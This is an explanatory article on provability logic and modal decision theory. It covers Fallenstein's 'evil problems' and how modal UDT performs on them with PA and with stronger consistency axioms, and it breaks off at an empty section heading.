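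A sentence defined in terms of itself may have no solution, or too many. No sentence p satisfies p ↔ ¬p, and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found independently in 1975, rules out both problems for p ↔ F(p) when every p in F(p) is inside a box. GL then proves H ↔ F(H) for some formula H that does not contain p. H is a fixed point of F. Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, also state the uniqueness result that GL proves any two fixed points of F equivalent. If p is the only variable in F, then H is closed.

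For example, the fixed point of ¬□p is ¬□⊥. A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. The fixed point of □p is ⊤, by Löb's theorem. The fixed-point theorem matters for decision theory because it gives every agent exactly one action on every problem, even when the problem refers to that action.

### Evaluating formulas by levels

There is an easy way to calculate whether a closed formula is provable and whether it is true. Logicians usually evaluate formulas of GL on a network of "possible worlds", where □X is true at a world if X is true at every world accessible from it. As *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) explains, the truth of a closed formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path leading onwards from that world. So we can replace the network with a single sequence of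 levels, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and use these rules:

- ⊤ is true at every level and ⊥ at none.
- ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔ work as usual within each level.
- □X is true at level n if X is true at every level below n.

There are no levels below 0, so every formula □φ is true at level 0, including □⊥. We can think of level 0 as a situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. PA is consistent but can't prove it, so we have to include this situation when we ask what PA proves.

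The formula □⊥ is false at level 1 and every higher level, because ⊥ is false at level 0. This gives us the values of ¬□⊥, and we can then work out the values of more complicated formulas.

| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

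To read off the results, we need three facts about a closed formula X:

- GL, and therefore PA, proves X exactly if X is true at every level.
- PA+k proves X exactly if X is true at level k and every level above it.
- X is true of the natural numbers exactly if it is true at all high enough levels.

The formula ¬□⊥ is false at level 0, so PA doesn't prove it. It is true from level 1 up, so it is true of the natural numbers and PA+1 proves it. The formula □□⊥ is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 up, so it is false of the natural numbers. Its negation ¬□□⊥ is true from level 2 up, so PA+2 proves it, but PA+1 doesn't because ¬□□⊥ is false at level 1. Since ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA and ¬□□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA+1, both unprovability results are instances of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

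The rule for PA+k follows from the rule for PA. PA+k has one additional axiom, ¬□…□⊥ with k boxes, which is false below level k and true from level k up. PA+k proves X exactly if PA proves that this axiom implies X. The implication is automatically true below level k, so X only has to be true from level k up.

The rule for truth works because the truth value of every closed formula eventually stops changing as the level rises. Čačić and Kovač (2013), in *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL*, cite the known result that each closed formula is equivalent to some combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only the ordinary connectives. Each of these building blocks is false at all high enough levels, and each is also false of the natural numbers, because PA proves only true sentences. So once every block in the combination has become false, the combination has the same truth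 value as it does in the natural numbers.

Löb's theorem for closed formulas is also easy to see in this picture. Suppose □X → X is true at every level. All boxes are true at level 0, so X is true there. That makes □X true at level 1, so X is true there as well, and so on. The fixed-point theorem has a similar explanation. If every p in F(p) is inside a box, the value of F(p) at level n depends only on the values of p below n. We can therefore fill in the values of p one level at a time, and each value is uniquely determined. By the theorem, some closed formula has exactly these values.

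### Agents and problems as lists of formulas

We can now replace Slepnev's programs with formulas. "Agent() returns 'one box'" and "Universe() returns 1,000,000" are both sentences of arithmetic. For decision theory, we only need to know how these sentences depend on each other and on what PA proves, not their internal structure.

Fallenstein calls a list of formulas "provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive" if GL proves that exactly one of them is true. For example, X and ¬X form such a list for any X. All four of Fallenstein's definitions use such lists.

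| Term | Formulas | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Modal agent | A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i" | None |
| Modal universe | U₁, …, Uₙ, where Uⱼ means "the outcome is the j-th best" | None |
| Decision problem | P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), which give the outcome | a₁, …, aₘ, for the agent's actions, anywhere |
| Decision theory | T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), which give the action | u₁, …, uₙ, for the outcomes, only inside boxes |

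A decision problem is thus a universe with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe. The definitions rank outcomes from best to worst but don't assign amounts of money to them. If several outcomes are equally good, Fallenstein joins their formulas with "or" and treats them as a single outcome.

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking one box and the best outcome be receiving $1,000,000. The agent gets the million if and only if it takes one box, so P₁(a) is a₁ and P₂(a) is ¬a₁. The problem needs only two outcomes because no agent in Slepnev's universe can receive nothing or $1,001,000.

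Problems can use the agent's action directly, but theories can use the outcome only inside boxes. In a comment on a post of Slepnev's, Fallenstein explains this difference by saying that the universe program may run the agent, while the agent may only reason about the universe. Without this restriction on theories, we could write a theory that takes action 1 exactly if the best outcome doesn't happen, so that T₁(u) is ¬u₁. In Newcomb's problem this agent would have to satisfy A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, which is impossible. This contradiction corresponds to the two programs calling each other forever.

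An agent can take different actions at different levels. For example, an agent whose formulas are □⊥ for action 1 and ¬□⊥ for action 2 takes action 1 at level 0 and action 2 at every other level. Its real action is the one it takes at high levels, which is action 2. But PA can't prove that the agent takes action 2, because it doesn't do so at level 0. Behaviour at low levels matters only because it affects what PA can prove.

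### Every theory has exactly one action on every problem

To find out what a theory T does on a problem P, we have to solve two sets of equations together. The theory gives the agent's action in terms of the outcome, and the problem gives the outcome in terms of the action:

A₁ ↔ T₁(U), …, Aₘ ↔ Tₘ(U)

U₁ ↔ P₁(A), …, Uₙ ↔ Pₙ(A)

Substituting the second set into the first gives Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for each action i. The outcome appears only inside boxes in T, so the agent's action now appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side, as the fixed-point theorem requires.

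The theorem covers one equation, but here there are m. A comment on *A primer on provability logic*, the tutorial that Fallenstein lists as background for this work, extends the theorem to m equations by solving the first for one variable, substituting the solution into the others, and repeating until no variables are left. So there is always a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The outcome is also unique, because GL lets us replace any formula with one that it proves equivalent.

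This answers a question that Lewis's game left open. For any theory and problem, the theory returns an action, and a self-referring problem can't produce a contradiction.

Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2017) works through small examples of a simple two-action rule in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 implies the best outcome, and otherwise takes action 2. In symbols, the rule is a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → u₁). Fallenstein's definition of a theory doesn't allow the right-hand side to contain the agent's own action, but the action is inside a box there, so we can remove it with the fixed-point theorem. Then T₁(u) is □u₁ and T₂(u) is ¬□u₁. To check this, we substitute □u₁ for a₁ on the right-hand side, which gives □(□u₁ → u₁). This implies □u₁ by Löb's axiom, and the converse is trivial.

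The simplified rule is to take action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will happen. This is equivalent to the original rule, though it looks like wishful thinking. In Newcomb's problem, we can work out what the agent does level by level. At level 0 every formula that begins with □ is true, so □U₁ is true, and the agent takes one box and gets the million. Since U₁ is true at level 0, □U₁ is true at level 1, so the agent takes one box there too. The same happens at every level, so A₁ is ⊤, and PA proves that the agent takes one box.

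If the payoffs are reversed, so that agents who take action 2 get the best outcome, □U₁ is still true at level 0. The agent therefore takes action 1 there, but now it gets the worse outcome. This makes U₁ false at level 0, so □U₁ is false at every higher level. From level 1 up, the agent takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. A₁ has the same values as □⊥, which is false of the natural numbers, so the agent really takes action 2.

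The table lists these two problems along with two in which the agent's action makes no difference.

| When the best outcome happens | P₁(a) | Solution for A₁ | What the agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ⊤ | ⊤ | Action 1 | Best outcome |
| Never | ⊥ | □⊥ | Action 2 | Worse outcome |
| If it takes action 1 (Newcomb's problem) | a₁ | ⊤ | Action 1 | Best outcome |
| If it takes action 2 | ¬a₁ | □⊥ | Action 2 | Best outcome |

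The rule gets the best outcome whenever it is available. Modal UDT, which the next section describes, extends this idea to any number of actions and outcomes.

The solution doesn't depend on how the programs are written, because the formulas describe only what the programs return. In the discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant noted that the agent has to find for itself where the universe runs copies of it. If someone scrambles the universe's code, the agent can still win as long as its formal system proves the scrambled program equivalent to the original.

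### Fairness as a provable formula

Fallenstein calls a problem extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The formula for this is

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b are the actions of two agents, and a ↔ b means that a₁ ↔ b₁, a₂ ↔ b₂ and so on are all true. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves this formula. This is the formal counterpart of Yudkowsky's requirement that the outcome depend only on what the agent chooses.

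A problem always passes if the agent's action appears only outside boxes in P, because the formula is then an ordinary tautology, and GL proves all of those. P may still contain boxes around other formulas. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the formula reduces to the statement that if a₁ and b₁ have the same truth value, then so do a₁ and b₁, and likewise for their negations.

GL lets us replace one formula with another only when GL proves the two equivalent. Two agents can take the same action without PA being able to prove that they do, so this rule does not make every problem extensional.

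Fallenstein's counterexample uses this gap. Suppose a problem gives the best outcome exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, so P₁(a) is □a₁. Compare an agent that always takes action 1, whose formula for that action is ⊤, with an agent that takes action 1 unless PA is inconsistent, whose formula is ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so both agents take action 1. For these two agents, extensionality requires

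(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

The left-hand side simplifies to ¬□⊥. The right-hand side simplifies to □¬□⊥, because □⊤ is always true. The formula is then ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, or "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency", which is false by Gödel's theorem. It is true at level 0 and false from level 1 up. The agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. The other agent also takes action 1 but gets a worse outcome, because PA can't prove that this agent will take action 1.

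The problem therefore depends on whether PA can prove what the agent will choose, as well as on the choice itself. Yudkowsky's stricter definition excludes this kind of dependence. Newcomb's problem also has it when the predictor relies on proofs instead of running the agent, and that version needs separate treatment.

Even problems that aren't extensional can't treat agents completely arbitrarily. Japaridze and de Jongh list a principle implying that if two agents take the same action and PA proves that they do, every decision problem gives them the same outcome. So a problem can give different outcomes to two agents that act alike only if PA can't prove that they act alike. In particular, no problem in this framework can base an agent's outcome on the length of its code or the name of its theory, because the formulas don't contain that information.

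Provable extensionality is also slightly stricter than fairness in the actual world. Suppose the best outcome goes to agents that take action 1 if ¬□□⊥ is true, and to agents that PA proves will take action 1 if □□⊥ is true. Since □□⊥ is false, whether an agent gets the best outcome actually depends only on whether it takes action 1. But at level 1, where □□⊥ is still true, the problem gives Fallenstein's two agents different outcomes for the same action. GL therefore can't prove that the problem is extensional, and neither can an agent that reasons in PA.

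## Constructing the evil problem and running modal UDT on it

Fallenstein's evil problem is a game, written as formulas, in which the goal is to act differently from the victim theory. The game involves two agents, the victim and the player, but a decision problem has a slot for only one, so Fallenstein starts with formulas that have two slots and then permanently fills one with the victim.

### Two slots, one filled permanently

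Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, with at least two of each. Let a stand for the player's action and b for the victim's. As before, a ↔ b says that the two take the same action. The two-slot formulas are:

- F₁(a, b) is ¬(a ↔ b), so the best outcome happens if the actions differ.
- F₂(a, b) is a ↔ b, so the second-best outcome happens if they are the same.
- F₃(a, b) and any later formulas are ⊥, so worse outcomes never happen.

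The next step is to find the victim's action. When the victim itself is playing, its action goes into both slots. If the victim theory is T, its action is therefore a list of formulas B with

Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every action i.

The fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution, which is unique up to provable equivalence.

Fallenstein then puts B into the second slot and leaves the first one open:

P(a) = F(a, B).

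This is the evil problem. It has one slot, as a decision problem should, and B stays the same whoever is playing.

If we put the player's action into both slots instead, we get F(a, a), the game Nesov described, in which no agent can get the best outcome. In the evil problem, every agent can get the best outcome except one that acts as the victim does.

### Proof that the victim loses

P is a decision problem because exactly one of its formulas is always true. The first two are negations of each other, and the rest are ⊥.

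The problem is also provably extensional, because the player's action never appears inside a box. Any boxes are in B, which contains no variable for the player's action. Two players who take the same action therefore either both match B or both differ from it, so they get the same outcome.

The victim takes action B on this problem. A theory's action on P is the only solution of A ↔ T(P(A)), and B is that solution because T(P(B)) is T(F(B, B)), which Fallenstein chose B to be equivalent to. The victim's outcome is therefore F(B, B). The formula for the second-best outcome is then B ↔ B, which is a tautology, so the victim gets the second-best outcome and PA can prove it.

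Finally, we need a rival that does better than the victim. One such rule takes action 2 if the victim takes action 1, and takes action 1 otherwise. Its formulas are ¬B₁ for action 1, B₁ for action 2 and ⊥ for any others. This rule doesn't depend on the universe it is in, which the definition of a decision theory allows. It differs from the victim at every level, so PA proves that it gets the best outcome. An even simpler rival always takes the same action, chosen to differ from the one the victim in fact takes. It also gets the best outcome, although PA may not be able to prove that it does.

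We can also find B without solving a self-referring equation. Whatever B is, F₁(B, B) is provably false and F₂(B, B) is provably true. GL lets us replace them with ⊥ and ⊤, which gives

B = T(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …).

The right-hand side is the action that T takes in a universe where the second-best outcome happens no matter what. No action is better than any other in that universe, so better reasoning can't help T choose. But T has to take one of them, and in the evil problem, every action except that one leads to the best outcome.

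These results are about formulas, but they also apply to programs with a halting oracle. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. We write a program that uses the oracle to check whether certain statements are provable. We then use its source code to show in PA that its output satisfies an equation of provability logic, and solve the equation in GL. This determines what the program does because, according to *A primer on provability logic*, the solution is unique even among arithmetical sentences that can't be written in the language of GL. A sentence such as "this program returns action 1" must therefore be equivalent to the formula we found.

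### What the theorem rules out

The theorem implies that no modal decision theory gets the best available outcome on every fair problem. For any single fair problem, though, some theory does. Each action has a fixed outcome, so at least one action leads to the best outcome available, and a rule that always takes that action can't be beaten on that problem. That rule still has an evil problem of its own.

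For example, suppose action 1 is taking one box, action 2 is taking both, and the victim is the rule "always take both boxes". The victim always takes action 2, so its evil problem gives the best outcome to agents that take action 1. The formula for this problem, P₁(a) = a₁, is also the formula for Newcomb's problem, so the two are the same in this framework. The evil problem of "always take one box" is Newcomb's problem with the payoffs reversed.

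The theorem also doesn't establish how much the victim loses, because the formulas only rank the outcomes. The best outcome may be worth a million dollars more than the second best, or only a cent more. To learn more about how a serious theory fails, we need to run one on its own evil problem.

### The modal UDT algorithm

Modal UDT is a version of updateless decision theory that chooses by searching for proofs. With the help of a halting oracle, it follows this procedure:

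```
ModalUDT():
    for each outcome, from best to worst:
        for each action, in order:
            if PA proves "ModalUDT() returns this action"
                    implies "Universe() returns this outcome":
                return this action
    return action 1
```

The agent first looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome. If it finds none, it looks for one that provably leads to the second-best outcome, and so on. It breaks ties by choosing the action listed first. If no action provably implies any outcome, it defaults to action 1.

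Slepnev's original version, posted as cousin_it, is equivalent to modal UDT except for the arbitrary default. It collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then takes the action paired with the best outcome. His simple two-action rule makes only the first of modal UDT's checks, so it can behave differently from modal UDT when the best outcome is unattainable.

With two actions and two outcomes, modal UDT makes at most four checks. One way to turn the program into a formula, which *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes for the general case, is to list every combination of successful and failed checks and note what the program returns for each. There are 16 combinations here, and modal UDT returns action 1 in 11 of them. We can write the result more briefly as

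A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → U₁) ∨ (¬□(A₂ → U₁) ∧ (□(A₁ → U₂) ∨ ¬□(A₂ → U₂))),

and A₂ is ¬A₁.

In Newcomb's problem U₁ is just A₁, so modal UDT first checks whether PA proves A₁ → A₁. PA does, so modal UDT takes one box and gets the million.

### Running modal UDT on its own evil problem

When modal UDT faces its own evil problem, U₁ is ⊥ and U₂ is ⊤, because the universe is comparing the agent with itself. We can work out each check level by level, using the rule that □X is true at a level if X is true at every lower level. This calculation follows from the rules for levels and is short enough to check by hand, though it isn't Fallenstein's.

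| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1: □(A₁ → U₁) | true | false | false |
| Check 2: □(A₂ → U₁) | true | true | false |
| Check 3: □(A₁ → U₂) | true | true | true |
| Modal UDT's action | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Modal UDT's outcome | second best | second best | second best |
| Outcome for an agent that always takes action 2 | best | second best | best |

At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1.

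At level 1, the first check fails because the agent took action 1 at level 0 without getting the best outcome. The second check succeeds because the agent didn't take action 2 at level 0, which makes "if it takes action 2, it gets the best outcome" vacuously true there. The agent therefore takes action 2.

At level 2, the second check also fails, because the agent took action 2 at level 1 and again didn't get the best outcome. The third check succeeds, because the agent got the second-best outcome every time it took action 1. The same happens at every higher level.

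So modal UDT really takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

With more actions, the agent tries each one once at low levels. If there are ten, it takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and so on up to action 10 at level 9. None of these gets the best outcome, so all ten checks for that outcome fail from level 10 up. The agent settles on action 1, and any agent that always takes one of the other nine actions does better.

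### Why the proof search can't find the winning action

In the two-action problem, we can work out from the table that action 2 leads to the best outcome. Modal UDT can search every proof in PA, but it doesn't find a proof of this because of the statement it is trying to prove.

The agent looks for a proof that if it takes action 2, it gets the best outcome. But PA proves that the agent gets the second-best outcome, because the universe compares the agent with itself. So PA could prove the implication only if it could prove that the agent doesn't take action 2.

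Suppose it could. Then the agent would find that proof during its search for the best outcome and take action 2, unless it had already found a similar proof for action 1, in which case it would take action 1. Either way, PA would have proved that the agent doesn't take the action it does take. Since PA proves only true things, neither proof exists. Both checks for the best outcome therefore fail, and the agent moves on to the second-best outcome. It immediately finds that action 1 implies this outcome, so it takes action 1.

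We can follow this argument because we assume that PA proves only true things. PA can't prove this about itself, so it can't prove that the agent's first two checks fail. In terms of levels, PA can't rule out level 1, where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The agent takes action 2 there, so PA can't prove that the agent takes action 1.

At level 1, the agent acts on a spurious proof, meaning a proof that an action implies an outcome which holds only because the agent provably doesn't take that action. cousin_it claims that spurious proofs never lead modal UDT to a suboptimal outcome, and leaves the proof as an exercise. The concern is that an agent might reject a good action because of a meaningless proof that it leads to a bad outcome. But if PA proves that the agent won't take some action, PA also proves that this action implies the best outcome, so one of the agent's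 checks for the best outcome succeeds. The agent then takes an action that provably implies the best outcome, and since PA proves only true things, it gets that outcome. As Fallenstein puts it in a comment on the post, the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

Modal UDT gets the second-best outcome on its evil problem, so it hasn't found any spurious proofs. Designers of such agents usually worry about spurious proofs, but this failure has a different cause.

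Earlier proof-searching agents guarded against spurious proofs with an explicit "chicken rule" that made them take any action they could prove they wouldn't take. Another commenter, abramdemski, points out that modal UDT has such a rule built in. A proof that the agent won't take an action is also a proof that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent has a reason to take it. The built-in rule protects modal UDT from being misled, but on the evil problem it also prevents PA from ever proving which action the agent will take.

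Arguably, modal UDT hasn't made a mistake here. cousin_it suggests that, intuitively, a fair deterministic problem is one where every choice provably implies some outcome, and says that the algorithm obviously gives the right answer on such problems. The evil problem meets this condition, because PA proves that the agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes action 1 and also if it takes action 2, so the two actions are equally good judged by those implications. But the problem gives the best outcome to other agents that take action 2. Whether modal UDT could also have got the best outcome depends on whether we ask what a different agent would have received or what this agent would have received if its own procedure had returned action 2.

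### The same payoffs in a simpler problem

A simpler problem gives the best outcome to agents that take action 2, so that P₁(a) is ¬a₁. Each action in fact leads to the same outcome in this problem as in the evil one, but modal UDT succeeds on the simpler problem, as does Slepnev's simple rule, because PA proves directly from the problem's definition that action 2 implies the best outcome.

The two problems differ only at level 1, where the evil problem rewards action 1 instead of action 2. Level 1 doesn't describe the real natural numbers, so the difference never affects what anyone actually receives, but it does affect what PA can prove. Fallenstein makes the general point that an agent's performance on a fair problem doesn't depend only on which outcome follows from each action, because it can be hard to determine what the outcomes are.

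For the same reason, a predictor can't defeat modal UDT by working out the table in advance and writing "reward action 2" into the universe's code. That would turn the evil problem into the simpler one, and modal UDT would win. The universe has to refer to modal UDT's own proof search, whose outcome PA can't settle.

Skalse considers a related defense of the losing theory. When information is incomplete, the rational choice may not be the one that pays most, just as buying a lottery ticket isn't rational even if the ticket happens to win. He replies that this doesn't directly apply to his boxes, because what the agent knows logically entails what is in them. Modal UDT falls between these two cases. The problem description determines which action wins, so chance plays no part, unlike in a lottery, but the agent's axioms are too weak to derive the answer.

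### Losing on another theory's evil problem

An evil problem can also defeat theories other than the one it was built from. Suppose the problem is built from Slepnev's simple rule. When the best outcome never happens, this rule takes action 1 at level 0 and action 2 at every higher level. Its actual action is 2, so its evil problem rewards action 1. The next table, again calculated from the rules for levels, shows how modal UDT does on this problem.

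| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action of the simple rule (the victim) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Modal UDT's action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Modal UDT's outcome | second best | second best | best | second best |

The first two levels go as they did before. At level 2, both checks for the best outcome fail, so the agent looks for the second-best outcome and takes action 1, which had led to that outcome at level 0. This time action 1 differs from the victim's action, so the agent gets the best outcome. That makes "action 1 implies the second-best outcome" false at level 2, so the third check fails from level 3 up. The only remaining check, whether action 2 implies the second-best outcome, succeeds, so the agent takes action 2.

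Modal UDT therefore loses to an agent that always takes action 1, on a problem built to defeat a different theory. The simple rule does better on modal UDT's evil problem, where it takes action 2 from level 1 up and gets the best outcome from level 2 up. Its search for a proof about action 1 fails, so it falls back on action 2, which happens to be the better action here, though the rule hasn't found a proof of that.

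Modal UDT fails on the simple rule's problem only because of level 0. At level 1 and above, action 1 always leads to the best outcome, so an agent that could assume PA's consistency would find the proof at its first check and take action 1.

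## Giving the agent stronger axioms

Modal UDT loses on its own evil problem because PA can't rule out the low levels, where the agent behaves differently from how it really behaves. Adding a true axiom to PA rules out some of those levels. The day after publishing the evil problems, Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA+φ instead of PA. The theorem compares modal UDT's outcome with those of other agents. As Fallenstein notes in *Third-person counterfactuals*, it doesn't address whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently.

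### Searching with an extra axiom

The box of GL stands for provability in PA, and GL has no separate symbol for provability in PA+φ. But by the deduction theorem, PA+φ proves X if and only if PA proves φ → X, so we can write "PA+φ proves X" as □(φ → X). If an agent needs several extra axioms, we can join them with "and" and treat them as one.

At level n, □(φ → X) is true if X is true at every lower level where φ is true. The agent therefore ignores any level where φ is false. Since φ is true of the natural numbers, it is true at all high enough levels, so the agent ignores only finitely many levels.

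The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The agent's formulas still contain the outcomes only inside boxes, so the agent is still a modal decision theory and takes exactly one action on every problem.

### An axiom that lists the payoffs

Fallenstein's first choice of φ is a complete and correct table of what each action leads to. For each action i, consider the rule that always takes it. If we put this rule into the problem, we get a closed formula for each outcome j, meaning "an agent that always takes action i gets the j-th best outcome". Call this formula Out(i, j). For each i, exactly one of these formulas is true, and we can call the corresponding outcome f(i). With m actions, the axiom is

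φ = Out(1, f(1)) ∧ Out(2, f(2)) ∧ … ∧ Out(m, f(m)).

Because the problem is extensional, every agent that takes action i gets outcome f(i), however it reached its decision. No agent can therefore do better than the best outcome in the table.

An easy example is the evil problem of Slepnev's simple rule, which gives the best outcome to action 1 if PA is consistent and to action 2 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so the correct table pairs action 1 with the best outcome and action 2 with the second best. Both entries reduce to ¬□⊥, so PA+φ is PA+1. Modal UDT loses when it uses PA but wins when it uses PA+1.

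On modal UDT's own evil problem, the table pairs action 1 with the second-best outcome and action 2 with the best. Both entries mean that the victim takes action 1, which is true at every level except level 1. The axiom φ is therefore equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. Modal UDT can use φ without circularity, because φ describes the action of the version using PA, and the version using PA+φ is a different agent.

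### Proof that the agent gets the best outcome

Let t be the best outcome in the table, and let w be the first action that leads to it. The first half of the proof shows that PA+φ proves "if the agent takes action w, it gets outcome t".

1. Suppose that φ is true and the agent takes action w.
2. The agent takes only one action, so its action is the same as that of the rule that always takes w.
3. The problem is provably extensional, so the agent gets the same outcome as that rule.
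4. By φ, that rule gets outcome t, so the agent does too.

GL can carry out every step, so PA+φ proves the implication, and the agent will find the proof if its search gets that far.

The second half shows that the search doesn't stop earlier. Suppose it did. Then PA+φ would prove that some action i implies some outcome j, where either j is better than t, or j is t and i comes before w in the list. The agent would take action i. Since φ is true, PA+φ proves only true things, so the agent would get outcome j. By extensionality, the table would then list j as the outcome of action i. But no outcome in the table is better than t, and w is the first action that leads to t. So no such proof exists, and the agent takes action w and gets outcome t.

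The theorem isn't trivial, even though φ already contains the answer, because φ doesn't specify which action the agent will take, and it isn't obvious that a proof-searching agent will make good use of a true table. Adding axioms also allows new proofs, some of which might be spurious, but the second half of the argument shows that the spurious ones can't lead the agent to a worse outcome.

The first half depends on provable extensionality, because φ describes only rules that always take the same action, and step 3 lets the agent apply φ to itself. The argument therefore fails for problems where the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

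This theorem adapts an earlier result about agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Fallenstein proved that result with Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fallenstein called the earlier result more complicated and promised to post it later, but it doesn't seem to have been published.

### Knowing what a rival gets

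Christiano suggested a different standard for an optimal theory. He argued that UDT should do at least as well as a competitor on any extensional problem if it can take into account what that competitor decides. He thought UDT was essentially the only theory with this property.

In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein proved a precise version of the first claim. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT with PA+φ does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory if φ is true and PA+φ proves both which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets.

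The proof resembles the first half of the previous one. Suppose the rival takes action 4 and gets the third-best outcome. By extensionality, if modal UDT also takes action 4, it also gets the third-best outcome, and PA+φ can prove this. The search therefore stops either at this pair or earlier, at a proof that some action implies an outcome at least as good. Either way, modal UDT takes the action in the proof it found, and it gets the corresponding outcome because PA+φ proves only true statements.

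The axioms now need to establish only one row of the table. The original theorem follows if we choose a rival that always takes the best action.

The axioms must establish more than what the rival does. On modal UDT's own evil problem, the rule "always take action 2" gets the best outcome. PA can prove that this rule takes action 2, but it can't prove that the rule gets the best outcome, because that depends on what modal UDT itself does. So modal UDT with PA takes action 1.

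### A consistency axiom is enough

Both versions of the theorem require a special axiom for each problem. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a simplification that Fallenstein worked out with Marcello Herreshoff. We can replace all the special axioms with a single series, PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on, whose axioms express only consistency.

This works because every closed formula keeps the same truth value from some level n up. So if φ is true of the natural numbers, PA+n proves it, and modal UDT can use PA+n instead of PA+φ. Any stronger system in the series also works, so for each fair problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome with PA+n for every large enough n.

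The comment calls the required fact about closed formulas an unpublished folk theorem, and a further note adds that the logician George Boolos had already proved it. Boolos's *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency* discusses a closely related problem that Harvey Friedman posed. Friedman's sentences are built from "PA is consistent" using "not", "and", and "PA with the added axiom A is consistent", where A is another such sentence. These are the closed formulas of GL in a different notation, because the last construction is ¬□¬A.

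We can find a suitable n without solving the problem, by counting how deeply the boxes in its formulas are nested. A formula with no boxes has the same value at every level, and putting a box around a formula delays the level at which its value settles by at most one. So a closed formula with boxes nested d deep has settled by level d. For example, □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥ has boxes nested two deep, so it has settled by level 2, and PA+2 proves it.

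According to the same note, Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

### Running stronger agents on evil problems

Every version of modal UDT in this series is a modal decision theory, so each has its own evil problem. Below, we run the versions on each other's problems, with two actions and two outcomes. The calculations follow from the rules for levels and aren't Fallenstein's. Instead of doing them by hand, readers can use Fallenstein and Soares's Haskell program, which runs modal UDT with any system in the series.

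The version with PA+k ignores all levels below k. Its check for a proof of X therefore succeeds at level n if X is true at every level from k to n − 1. When n is at most k, there are no such levels, so the first check succeeds automatically and the agent takes action 1.

The first table shows the version with PA+1 on the problem built from the version with PA.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
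|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action of the PA version (the victim) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action of the PA+1 version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome for the PA+1 version | second best | best | second best | best |

At level 2, the agent considers only level 1, where it took action 1 and got the best outcome because the victim took action 2. It therefore takes action 1 again, but the victim has returned to action 1, so the agent gets the second-best outcome. That outcome makes the first check fail from level 3 up. The second check, for a proof that action 2 implies the best outcome, succeeds at level 3 because the agent hasn't taken action 2 at level 1 or 2. The agent then takes action 2 and gets the best outcome, and does the same at every higher level.

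PA+1 is too weak to prove the correct table for this problem. It can't rule out level 1, where the victim takes action 2 and an agent that also took action 2 would get only the second-best outcome. But the PA+1 version of the agent doesn't take action 2 at that level, so "if it takes action 2, it gets the best outcome" is true there. Proving the whole table is enough for the agent to succeed, but it isn't necessary.

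The next table shows three versions on the problem built from the PA+1 version.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action of the PA+1 version (the victim) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome for the PA+1 version | second best | second best | second best | second best | second best |
| Action of the PA version | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome for the PA version | second best | best | second best | second best | second best |
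| Action of the PA+2 version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome for the PA+2 version | second best | second best | best | second best | best |

The victim behaves much like the PA version did on its own problem, but one level later. It tries action 2 at level 2, gets nothing for it, and settles on action 1.

The PA version also loses here. It takes action 2 at level 1 and gets the best outcome, but at level 2 both it and the victim take action 2. From level 3 up, its search for a proof that action 2 implies the best outcome therefore fails, and it takes action 1.

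The PA+2 version wins in the same way that the PA+1 version won on the previous problem, with everything shifted up one level. It loses on its own evil problem, but the PA+3 version wins on that problem.

More generally, the version with PA+j wins on the evil problem built from PA+k if j is greater than k, and loses otherwise. The rule "always take action 2" wins on all of these problems.

### Does the winner only think for longer?

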